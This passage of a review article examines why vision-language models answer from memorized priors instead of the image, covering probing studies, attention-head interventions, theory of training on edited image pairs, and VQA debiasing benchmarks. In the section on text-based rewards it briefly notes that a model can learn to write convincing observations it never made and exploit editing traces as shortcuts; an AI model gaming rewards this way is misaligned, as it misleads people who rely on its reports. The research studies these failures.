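Alzahrani and colleagues got smaller effects from related experiments on CounterCount. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question had almost no effect, which suggests that the picture alone is enough to trigger recall. Keeping the counted parts sharp and blurring everything else raised mean accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points. The blur may have had a limited effect because a sharp leg or feather still shows that the animal is a bird.

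Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35.2% more attention to the parts it was supposed to count when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, and Gemma-3-4B gave 19.6% more. However, artificially increasing this attention raised mean accuracy by only 3.3 points across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Low attention to those parts therefore accompanies wrong answers, but it may not cause most of them.

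### Reading the count from the model's internal states

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, compared a model's internal states for 197 matched pairs from VLMBias. Each pair uses the same question for an ordinary image and an altered one, such as a two-legged and a three-legged ostrich. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for the altered image. Rewording the question as "Count the legs of this animal" hardly helped.

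Zhou and colleagues used probes to test whether the true count was present inside the model. A probe is a small network that learns to predict a fact from another model's internal states, without changing that model. They trained one probe for each of the decoder's 36 layers. Each probe took the state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer, and gave a probability for each count from one to nine. They trained the probes on 19,753 ordinary images that the model had counted correctly, not on the altered pictures.

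For some altered images, the model gave the memorized count. In 49.8% of these failures, a probe gave the true count a probability above one half in at least one intermediate layer where probes were more than 90% accurate on new counting images. The share was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. In later layers, the probes' predictions shifted increasingly towards the memorized count.

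A successful probe shows that a state contains information about the count, but not that the model uses it. The probe may combine faint traces in a way that the model's later layers never do. An unsuccessful probe is even weaker evidence, because the count may be present in the image tokens, which these probes did not read. Checking many layers also gives each image several chances to pass the threshold. The 49.8% is therefore only a rough guide to how many failures occur because the model doesn't use information it has.

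Zhou and colleagues next tested whether changes inside the model went along with changes in its answer. For pair $p$ and layer $l$, let $s_{p,l}$ be the probe's score for the altered count minus its score for the usual count, and let $t_p$ be the same difference in the model's own output scores. The effects of the edit on the internal state and on the output are

$$u_{p,l} = s_{p,l}^{\text{altered}} - s_{p,l}^{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad M_p = t_p^{\text{altered}} - t_p^{\text{ordinary}}$$

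If the model acts on the information that the probe reads, pairs with a large $u$ should also have a large $M$. A one-standard-deviation increase in $u$ was associated with an increase in $M$ of only 0.12 in layers 12 to 23, but 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model showed the same late rise, though the rise began at different depths.

These are correlations, so Zhou and colleagues also intervened in the 3B model. They ran it on the ordinary image, replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from the altered image, and then ran the remaining layers. Replacing the state in the middle layers had little effect. The average shift towards the altered count rose from 0.07 to 0.22 at layer 27, almost entirely in that layer's attention step, and reached 0.30 at the last layer.

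A swap at the last layer reproduces the output for the altered image, so 0.30 is the whole average effect of altering the image. This effect multiplies the odds of the altered count against the usual one by only about 1.35, which is why the answer so rarely changed. The weak effect of earlier swaps is harder to interpret, because only the last token's state came from the altered image and later layers could still overwrite it with information from the ordinary image.

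Zhou and colleagues also trained the 3B model on VLMBias pairs with GRPO, updating only the language decoder through LoRA. Accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then moved trained layers into the original model. Moving only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%, and moving the last 14 to 20 layers produced the largest improvement. The image encoder had not changed, so its output may already have contained enough detail to answer many of these questions. But the training data included 30 slightly varied copies of each image from the same benchmark, so the model may have memorized some of the answers.

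### Where the conflict is settled

Several other studies find that memory and image compete in the later layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer directly into word probabilities. When they asked about the colour of "this strawberry", models generally favoured the visible colour by the middle layers. But the leading answer switched between the remembered and the visible colour at least once in 58% of cases in LLaVA-Next, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

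Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used the same method to look for individual attention heads that favour either common sense or the image. They showed models implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the". In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, they picked the 20 heads that most favoured the commonsense word ("moon") and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture ("sun"). Both groups were concentrated in the last layers. The heads favouring the picture gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with less than 30% for the heads favouring common sense.

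Ortu and colleagues then changed these attention weights while the model was answering. Without intervention, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the commonsense word in 27% of cases. Strengthening the first group's attention to the text and weakening the second group's attention to the image raised this to 74%, and the reverse lowered it to 16%. The same intervention on 100 random heads made little difference. The chosen heads therefore influence the outcome, although the logit lens only approximates what each head contributes. In these scenes, unlike in leg counting, the answer usually matched the image even without intervention.

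In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on pictures of recoloured objects. They asked each model what colour the object was in the picture and what colour it usually is. To find the heads that changed the answer, they copied the output of one head at a time from the run on one question into the run on the other. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a marked effect, and these were mostly in the second half of the network.

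Silencing the 8 to 24 heads in each model that promoted the switch changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the visible colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report what is visible by default and need a few extra heads to answer from memory. The pattern was weaker in a smaller test with other kinds of odd scene, where 38% to 59% of memory answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones changed.

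It is not yet clear that these heads cause the wrong answer about the peacock. In the main experiment, Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, so the model gave the remembered colour only when the question asked for it. When they instead selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, silencing those heads changed up to 40.6% of visual answers, a less one-sided result than in the main experiment. Neither this study nor that of Ortu and colleagues tested whether the same heads determine the answer when a model miscounts legs.

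### When perception is the limit

Worked examples helped less when counting was hard. With Wang and colleagues' altered animals, the gains were smaller for four or five legs than for fewer. They also tested the models on 450 drawings of plain shapes, 50 for each number of shapes from 8 to 16. There is no usual number of circles in a drawing, so memory could not mislead the models. Examples gave no consistent improvement, and for some numbers, such as 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with them than without.

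CounterCount shows a similar limit. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the counted part appeared twice to 20% when it appeared seven or more times. Accuracy did not fall this way on ordinary images, presumably because a model can answer correctly by recalling the usual number.

A closer view sometimes helps, as it did for the three-legged bird in *BaseRSI*. Sun and colleagues gave models cropped and enlarged views of altered images and asked the same questions. This helped the closed models they tested but had weak or negative overall effects on several open ones, so too little detail is unlikely to be the only reason those open models fail.

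Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between tasks. On altered colours, 16 examples raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 70.0% to 96.7%, removing 89% of its errors. On altered leg counts, the same model rose from 4.2% to 35.8%, removing only 33% of its errors, while Gemma-4-31B rose from 21.3% to 70.1%, removing 62%. These percentages are closer to minimum estimates of how often the models fail because they don't use an alteration they can see, since some of the remaining errors may also come from answering from memory.

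This matters most for small models. On altered leg counts, examples raised the accuracy of the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL by only 11.0 and 8.6 points. Smaller models may perceive less, but they may also learn less from a prompt, in which case examples would not help even if the models perceived every leg. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels on 32 examples of simple drawings, the 235B model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B model's fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%.

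For the larger models, most errors about colour and many errors about small numbers of parts look like failures to use available evidence, which training the decoder could plausibly correct. For larger counts, training a model to rely on the image will not help much if its counting is unreliable, and could make it replace a correct memory with a wrong count on ordinary pictures.

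## What theory predicts about training on edited pairs

If a model can see a peacock's third leg but answers from memory, an obvious remedy is to train it on pictures for which memory gives the wrong answer. Much of this training uses pairs of images that share a question and most of their content but have different correct answers. A few mathematical results predict what a model can learn from such pairs, though some of them hold only for very simple models.

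### Why memory cannot solve balanced pairs

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) used the basic argument in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, when they rebuilt a popular dataset of questions about photographs. For each question about an image $I$ with answer $A$, they asked workers to find a similar image $I'$ for which the same question has a different answer $A'$. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

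The argument also works with probabilities. Suppose a model that ignores the image is asked how many legs a peacock has, and gives probability $p$ to "two" and $p'$ to "three". These sum to at most 1. For a pair with one two-legged and one three-legged peacock, its expected accuracy and average loss are therefore

$$\frac{p+p'}{2} \le \frac{1}{2}, \qquad -\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln p + \ln p'\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\ln(pp') \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

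The second bound holds because two probabilities that sum to at most 1 have a product of at most 1/4. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to "two" and 0.1 to "three" has an average loss of 1.20 on the pair. If the training set instead had nine ordinary peacocks for every altered one, the same model's loss would be 0.33, the lowest possible without using the image. Training on balanced pairs therefore pushes a model away from recall much more strongly.

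Answers have to be balanced for each question, not just across the dataset. In the original dataset, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting with "Is the man standing". Even with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall, a model could still guess from the wording. Similarly, if every bird in a training set has three legs and every dog has four, a model can learn one number for each animal.

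Real datasets are only roughly balanced. For about 9% of Goyal and colleagues' questions, the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the old one. If 9% of pairs share an answer, a model that ignores the image can get up to 54.5% right instead of 50%. Workers also found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, sometimes because it would have had to show something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. Conflict images show these rare cases, which helps explain why later researchers edited images instead.

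A loss below 0.69 on balanced pairs proves that a model uses something in the image, but not that it counts the legs. Any visible difference between edited and unedited pictures would be enough to lower the loss. If every edit adds one leg and leaves a visible trace, a model can reach zero loss by adding one to the usual number whenever a picture looks edited.

### Traces left by the editing tool

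Image generators leave statistical fingerprints that other models can detect. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that adding generated images to a biased set of real ones cannot remove every misleading cue. Let $Y$ be the label, $B$ the feature that misleadingly predicts it, and $G$ whether an image is real or generated. However many generated images one adds, the combined data still satisfy

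$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y)$$

Adding generated images leaves the real ones as biased as before. The theorem assumes that real and generated images come from different distributions, and it describes the data, not what a model will learn from them.

Their example involves landbirds, which mostly appear on land, and waterbirds, which mostly appear on water. Suppose there are 95 real photographs of each kind of bird in its usual setting and 5 in the other setting. Adding 90 generated landbirds on water and 90 generated waterbirds on land makes all four combinations equally common. But a model can still predict the bird that usually goes with the background in real photographs, and the other bird in generated ones. This rule classifies 370 of the 380 images correctly, or 97%, without looking at any bird. In a training set that combines real photographs of ordinary birds with generated pictures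 of three-legged ones, the kind of animal corresponds to the background.

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, found that models do pick up such cues. Their training photographs showed more men than women, so they balanced the numbers by replacing people with an image generator, which meant that generated people were more often women. For the test, they regenerated one random body part in each photograph, which left the true ratio of men to women at 2.3. One image classifier's predicted ratio fell from 3.7 on the original photographs to 1.5 on the retouched ones, and the ratio in one captioning model's output fell from 2.5 to 0.8. When every person in the training images was generated, the ratios barely moved, from 1.9 to 1.8 and from 1.7 to 1.6.

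Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found the same kind of shortcut in a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which had partly learned that an edited image has no lesion. The model answered questions such as "Is there a polyp?" about medical images, some of which had the polyp or other lesion painted over. After training in which every edit erased a lesion, it reported only 6.8% of erased lesions as present. But when an unfamiliar tool edited some other part of the image, the model denied 43.2% of the lesions that were still there.

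Gurram reduced this error by adding control edits, which use the same tool and shape but leave the lesion intact. The share of intact lesions reported as absent fell to 16.0% with control edits alone and 23.2% with the full training recipe. Some of these errors are probably ordinary misses, since the fully trained model also missed 15% to 20% of lesions in unedited images. Training with four editing tools instead did not clearly improve results on a tool not used in training.

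Balancing the answers without edits did not work either. When Gurram kept the same share of "absent" answers but used unedited healthy images for them, the model still reported 73.5% of erased lesions. Healthy and diseased images differ in many ways, so a model can tell them apart without relying on the lesion.

Another precaution, which Wang and colleagues took in their tests, is to produce both kinds of image with the same generator. Le, Lal and Howard (2023) did this for training pairs in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, but the two sides still differed in quality. Annotators matched 79% of images made from original captions to the right caption, but only 67% of those made from altered captions. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a control that starts from an existing picture, in which the same editor processes the original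 with an instruction to preserve its content. Both images would then be edited, although a request for an extra leg may still leave stronger traces than a request to change nothing.

### When edits change only some of the relevant features

Even perfect edits can teach a model to rely only on the features that were edited. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied this problem in language tasks, where people make small edits to a text to change its correct label. In one example, a text describes two children eating a pizza, and a model has to judge whether a second sentence follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it false, and so does changing "two" to "three". A model trained only on edits of the first kind can learn to check verbs and ignore numbers.

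They showed the effect exactly in a linear model, building on an earlier linear analysis by Kaushik, Setlur and Hovy (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Here is a version for images. A model has to decide whether a picture shows an ordinary peacock ($y=1$) or an odd one ($y=-1$). It receives a noisy measurement of the colour, the legs and the background:

$$x_i = y\mu_i + \text{noise}, \qquad \mu_{\text{colour}} = 0.5,\quad \mu_{\text{legs}} = 0.87,\quad \mu_{\text{background}} = 1$$

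The noise has a variance of 1. All three measurements predict the label in the original training data, but the background no longer predicts it in the test. The model's score is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights chosen by least squares. Its error is the average squared difference between this score and that of an ideal model that uses only colour and legs.

| Training data | Weight on colour | Weight on legs | Weight on background | Error |
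|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Pairs with colour and legs edited | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs with only colour edited | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

An edit moves the chosen measurement to the typical value for the opposite label and leaves the others unchanged. If people edit both colour and legs, the same background appears equally often with both labels, so it no longer predicts the label and the model correctly ignores it. If they edit only the colour, the legs no longer predict the label either. The model then ignores the legs too and does worse than it would have without any edited pictures.

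Partial editing is not always harmful. Let $a$ be the squared strength of the edited feature, where the squared strengths of colour and legs add up to 1. The error after partial editing is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

compared with 1/6 for the original pictures alone, so partial editing makes things worse only if $a$ is below 0.5. In the table, $a$ is 0.25. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited features in the test data. With that term included, the threshold is 0.5.

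This result concerns a single question. A vision-language model can treat "What colour is this peacock?" and "How many legs does it have?" differently, so training on colour edits need not make it ignore legs when asked about them, though it may not teach it to count them either. The analogy is closer for different edits that affect the same question. For example, if every altered animal has its extra leg between the hind legs, a model could learn to check only there.

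Joshi and He also tested the idea on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They compared training on 1,400 unedited examples with training on 1,400 examples, half of which were edited in a single way. Training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on edits involving negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on a broader type of edit, which replaced whole phrases, improved results on three of the five other types and worsened them on two. On a second task, training on another narrow type of edit, word replacement, improved results on every other type tested.

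When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples constant, accuracy on a different dataset rose. They also tried a larger training set of 7,000 examples, 90% of them unedited. With this set, training on insertions no longer reduced accuracy on negation, which was 77.3% with or without the edits, but the benefit for new insertions shrank to less than one point. Because the larger set also had more examples in total, the mix of edited and unedited examples may not be the only cause of these changes.

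Edits can also add misleading cues. In Joshi and He's data, editing strengthened the association between negation words and contradictions. On a test where this association gives the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, also found that edited data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data on one of the same tasks.

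### What a reward based on text cannot teach

*Evidence-RL* (2026) examines a different limit, which comes from the training signal rather than the pictures. Suppose two models correctly answer "two" for an ordinary peacock, one by counting and the other from memory. A reward that depends only on the question and the answer is the same for both.

Let $I$ be the image, $Q$ the question, $\hat{Y}$ the model's output and $S$ the reward. Let $G$ be 1 if the relevant visual evidence produced the answer and 0 if it did not. The argument assumes that the reward does not depend on the image once the question and output are fixed, written $S \perp I \mid (\hat{Y}, Q)$. A judge that reads only text meets this condition. Such a judge has no access to how the model reached its answer either, so

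$$I(S; G \mid \hat{Y}, Q) = 0$$

The $I(\cdot)$ on the left is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that the reward contains no information about grounding beyond what is already in the text, and a better judge would not change this.

The text may still contain clues, such as reasoning that cites the usual number of legs, but a model can also learn to write convincing observations it never made.

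The assumption fails when the correct answers differ within an image pair. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, "two" earns 1 on the ordinary peacock and 0 on the three-legged one. The same answer to the same question now earns a different reward depending on the image, so a model that answers only from memory loses half the available reward. Ordinary rewards for correct answers can therefore discourage recall if the training data include conflict images.

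A second result in the paper does not need this assumption. If two models produce the same distribution of images, questions, answers and rewards, then any training objective that is an average over those quantities,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(I, Q, \hat{Y}, S)\right]$$

has the same value for both. The function $\phi$ can be anything, so this holds even if the judge sees the image. A model that counts legs and one that detects edits and adds one can give identical answers throughout training, in which case the objective cannot favour the one that counts.

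Training can separate them only by using inputs on which they behave differently, or by examining something other than their answers. Control edits and edits of varying size provide such inputs. The reward in *Evidence-RL* instead uses the answer's probability, checking whether hiding the relevant part of the image lowers it more than hiding other parts. *Evidence-RL* assumes, without proving it, that this check gives information about grounding.

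Distillation is similarly ambiguous because a student can match its teacher's answer to one image while relying on different evidence. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose training the student on how the teacher's predictions change between two images. They prove that errors common to both images cancel out in this training term. An editing trace that appears in only one image would not cancel out.

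### Predictions for vision-language models

These arguments lead to three predictions about training on altered images, each of which goes beyond what anyone has proved.

| Prediction | What is proved | What is extrapolated | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow edits transfer poorly | A linear model ignores relevant features that the edits leave unchanged | Large models that answer many kinds of question behave similarly | Training on colour edits alone greatly improves leg counting |
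| Varied edits transfer better | Editing every relevant feature gives the ideal linear model | Adding some more kinds of edit helps with kinds still left out | More kinds of edit bring no gain when the number of images stays the same |
| Ordinary images prevent a habit of unusual answers | No fixed answer is right for more than half of balanced pairs | A model will not find another cue that tells it when to give the unusual answer | A model trained on balanced pairs gives unusual answers to ordinary pictures from a new source |

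The first prediction is the least certain. The linear model learns from scratch, whereas a vision-language model may already be able to count legs and name colours before this training. If so, the training only needs to shift weight from recall to looking in the weighted sum of Wang and colleagues. Colour edits could then improve counting if one mechanism sets that weight for all questions, but not if each type of question has its own weight. Both possibilities can fit the training data equally well. Colour examples in a prompt help only a little with counting legs, which suggests separate weights, but changing a model's parameters may work differently.

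The third prediction also depends on how many ordinary images the training includes. Suppose a model reads the number of legs correctly 90% of the time and otherwise confuses two with three. On balanced pairs, always trusting that reading gives the highest accuracy. With nine ordinary birds for every altered one, a reading of "three" is right only half the time. If only one bird in a thousand has three legs, a reading of "three" is right less than 1% of the time, and answering from memory is far more accurate. More ordinary images protect a model's accuracy on everyday pictures but weaken the pressure to stop using memory.

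## Supervised training on balanced and altered images

Researchers began training models on balanced images in 2016, before today's vision-language models existed. The models of that time took a photograph and a question, and chose from a list of one to three thousand common answers instead of writing their own. They also learned many of their priors from the training questions. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began with "What sport is" in the original visual question answering (VQA) dataset. A model could correctly answer 87% of the questions that began with "Do you see a" by always answering "yes".

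### Balanced photographs

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, a dataset of balanced pairs. Workers chose each second photograph from the 24 images most similar to the first, making sure the question still made sense. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. The dataset has about 1.1 million image–question pairs.

Goyal and colleagues retrained three existing models on this data. The table shows scores on balanced test questions for the strongest, MCB, and for a model that received only the question.

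| Training data | MCB | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 54.2% | 41.4% |
| Balanced, same size | 56.1% | 41.5% |
| Balanced, about twice the size | 59.1% | 43.0% |

MCB scored 60.4% on the original test questions and about 6 points lower on the balanced ones. Training on balanced data of the same size raised its accuracy on the balanced questions by 1.9 points. The question-only model's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that MCB made better use of the image rather than just guessing better. But the whole gain came from yes-or-no questions and questions about numbers. On all other questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 47.4%, and it rose only with the larger dataset.

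Scoring the pairs together is a stricter test. Another model, HieCoAtt, answered both questions in a pair correctly 13.5% of the time after training on the original data and 17.7% after training on the balanced data. After the balanced training, it still gave the same answer for both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%.

The training and test questions in VQA v2 still had similar answers, so a model could benefit from any remaining imbalance. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore rearranged the data into VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as "What color is the" and "white", and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. An answer common in training for one type of question could then be rare or absent in the test.

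MCB's accuracy fell from 59.7% on VQA v2 to 36.3% on VQA-CP, and another model, SAN, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%. MCB got only 41.0% of yes-or-no questions right, which is worse than random guessing. A model would do this badly if it had learned to answer "yes" to the types of question whose test answer is usually "no".

These results show how readily the models learned priors, but they do not show that balanced pairs failed to help. The VQA-CP rearrangement sorts questions by their answers, so it often separates the two photographs in a pair. The VQA-CP training data is therefore much less balanced than the VQA v2 training data.

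### Edited images raise the scores

By 2020, several groups were using software to make new training examples from existing ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) introduced a method called CSS in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, which does this by hiding the part of the picture that the answer depends on. For a question such as "What color is the man's tie?", CSS first finds objects whose names are similar to words in the question or answer. It then uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each object contributes to the correct answer, and masks the ones that contribute most. With the tie hidden, the question has no correct answer, so CSS only marks the old answer as wrong ("not green"). It masks important words in the question in a similar way.

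Chen and colleagues combined CSS with LMH, an earlier method that makes a model concentrate on questions that cannot be answered from their wording alone. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 52.5% to 59.0%. Adding CSS to a plain model called UpDn raised accuracy only from 39.7% to 41.2%, so most of the gain depended on combining it with LMH.

*MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) edited pictures to change the correct answer to a question about them. The software used existing outlines of objects to delete one or more of them, and an inpainting network filled the gap so that the shape of the hole would not reveal the answer. If a photograph shows three people and the software removes one, the answer to "How many people are there?" becomes "two". Other edits removed an object that the question did not mention and left the answer unchanged, much like the control edits in Gurram's later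 work on medical images.

The software also inverted the colours of objects. This turns a yellow banana blue, so some of the training pictures were conflict images. The software made about 160,000 pictures with objects removed and 31,000 with changed colours. Another 489,000 examples changed the question instead, for instance by adding the word "not".

Training used each original example together with its edited version. An extra loss term trained the model to make its two answers differ about as much as the two correct answers did. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 61.7% for UpDn and from 46.2% to 69.5% for LXMERT, a stronger model. On VQA v2, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 70.2%.

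### Two critiques of the gains

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a program can score highly on VQA-CP without using the image or reading past the first few words of the question. The most common answers to a type of question in training tend to be the least common in the test, so they wrote a program that guesses at random but favours answers that were rare in training. If 80% of the training answers to a type of question are "yes", the program answers "no" 80% of the time. It got 83.3% of yes-or-no questions and 49.3% of number questions right, more than any published method in their comparison.

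A trained model could exploit the same pattern. When Teney and colleagues blocked an ordinary model's first choice of answer, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 43.0% to 82.4%. On 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where the usual answers had not changed, it fell from 79.5% to 44.1%. Most studies retrained the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and the problem is harder to detect, instead of running this second check on the same model. Almost all of them also used the test set to choose their settings, which favours any setting that happens to reverse the training answers.

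Teney and colleagues did not test CSS, and their paper came out before *MUTANT*. Their random guesser is still a useful comparison for both:

| Method on VQA-CP | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, reversed | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| LMH | 69.8% | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| LMH with CSS | 84.4% | 49.4% | 48.2% |
| UpDn | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% |
| UpDn with MUTANT | 88.9% | 49.7% | 50.8% |
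| LXMERT | 42.8% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| LXMERT with MUTANT | 93.2% | 67.2% | 57.8% |

CSS scores about the same as random guessing on yes-or-no and number questions. *MUTANT* does better, especially with LXMERT, but part of its largest gains may come from learning which answers to avoid. LXMERT with *MUTANT* got 67.2% of number questions right on VQA-CP but only 54.2% on VQA v2. A model that relied only on the image should not do much better just because the usual answers have changed. However, the two test sets contain different questions, so this comparison is not proof.

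Random guessing gets almost none of the other questions right, because they have so many possible answers. Teney and colleagues recommended judging methods on these questions alone. The gains on them are far smaller than the overall gains. CSS gained 2.7 points, compared with 6.5 overall. *MUTANT* gained 4.7 points with UpDn and 2.3 with LXMERT, compared with 22.0 and 23.3 overall.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods that train a model to respond to the right part of the picture. HINT uses maps of where people looked when answering. SCR uses people's written explanations to identify the important objects. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant regions and with regions chosen at random:

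| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Pointing the model to the right place made no difference to its accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues think the training helped by weakening what the model had memorized. Its accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%, and it also fell on VQA v2. To test this explanation, they dropped the regions and trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the data. This raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%.

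They did not test methods that edit the image, so their result does not directly apply to CSS or *MUTANT*. But CSS uses a similar training signal, because the target for a masked image is often a score of zero for every answer. A fair test of CSS would mask random objects and use the same targets. If accuracy rose as much as it does with CSS's chosen objects, the choice of objects would not explain the gain.

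### Instructions that are false about the picture

Later models generate their answers and learn from conversations about images. The early conversation data was also imbalanced, because nearly all its instructions described the picture correctly. According to the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), models trained on this data tended to answer "yes" to everything.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LRV-Instruction, a dataset designed to correct this. GPT-4 wrote both positive instructions, which fit the picture, and negative ones, which do not. Some negative instructions mention objects or activities that are not in the picture, some give an object in the picture the wrong attributes, and some change a fact that the instruction relies on. For a photograph of a brown dog on a sofa, negative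 instructions might ask what the cat is doing or whether the white dog is asleep.

*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) attributes much of LRV-Instruction's effect to its negative examples, because they can teach a model to answer "no" to misleading instructions. This is different from learning to trust an unusual picture, since the dataset's photographs are unaltered and the errors are in the text. The training might help a model answer "no" when asked whether a three-legged bird has two legs. But a model that has learned to say "no" to anything that sounds unlikely could also deny that the bird has three.

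*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that models still have trouble rejecting false statements. Fang and colleagues asked models to fill in a missing word in a caption. One picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." They also asked each model separate questions about what the picture showed. Among cases where a model chose the wrong word without the picture, they compared those where it kept that word when given the picture with those where it corrected it.

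| Question about the picture | Correct when the model kept the wrong word | Correct when the model changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played? | 64–93% | 78–99% |
| Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball? | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer? | 16–30% | 53–61% |

The ranges cover four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models usually confirmed what was true but often failed to reject what was false. Fang and colleagues interpret the results in the last row as a failure to exclude misleading details. But the correct answer is always "yes" in the first two rows and always "no" in the last, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern. If that is the cause, training on balanced instructions might improve the answers to these questions without improving the models' perception.

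Fang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the relevant visual details that the caption already mentions. Four of five models gave more correct completions when coverage was higher, and all five gave fewer when the prior was stronger. Because coverage describes the prompt rather than the training data, and the study did not train any models, its results don't show how varied a training set needs to be.

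Even when a model answered all the separate questions correctly, its accuracy at filling in the missing word was 2 to 8 points lower if its prior was very strong. This is another sign that models do not always use what they can recognize in an image.

### Contrasting an edited picture with the original

In *CF-VLM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) added false pictures as well as false text. They started with 8.6 million captioned images from the web. For each one, a language model wrote an altered caption and an image generator drew a matching picture. Some alterations changed a single attribute, such as the colour, number or position of an object. Others changed the action or its outcome, for example from hitting a ball to missing it.

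Much of the work used CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors and measures their similarity $S(I, T)$. One part of the training compares the original caption $T_a$ with its own image $I_a$ and with several edited images $I_j$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; \max_j S(I_j, T_a) - S(I_a, T_a) + m\right)$$

The margin $m$ sets how much better the original image has to match the caption than the closest edited image does. Suppose the caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the original image and 0.28 to the closest edited image, and the margin is 0.10. The loss is then 0.08, and it reaches zero only when the gap between the two similarities grows to 0.10. Two other loss terms keep ordinary images matched with their captions and make the original pair score higher than a fully altered pair.

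The main tests, including the ConMe benchmark, check whether a model can tell a correct caption from one with a wrong object, attribute or relation. Qwen-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 79.5% on ConMe before training and 82.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding false captions raised the score to 84.1%, and the full method raised it to 87.6%. In a comparison using CLIP, altered images alone were hardly better than altered captions alone. Accuracy was 54.4% without altered examples, 55.9% with altered captions only, 56.1% with altered images only, and 59.1% with both.

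Zhang and colleagues also left out one kind of edit at a time when training CLIP, and then tested it on the kind they had left out:

| Kind left out | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained on the other kinds | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 55.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| Attributes | 56.4% | 58.2% | 60.4% |
| Relations | 51.2% | 53.3% | 56.6% |

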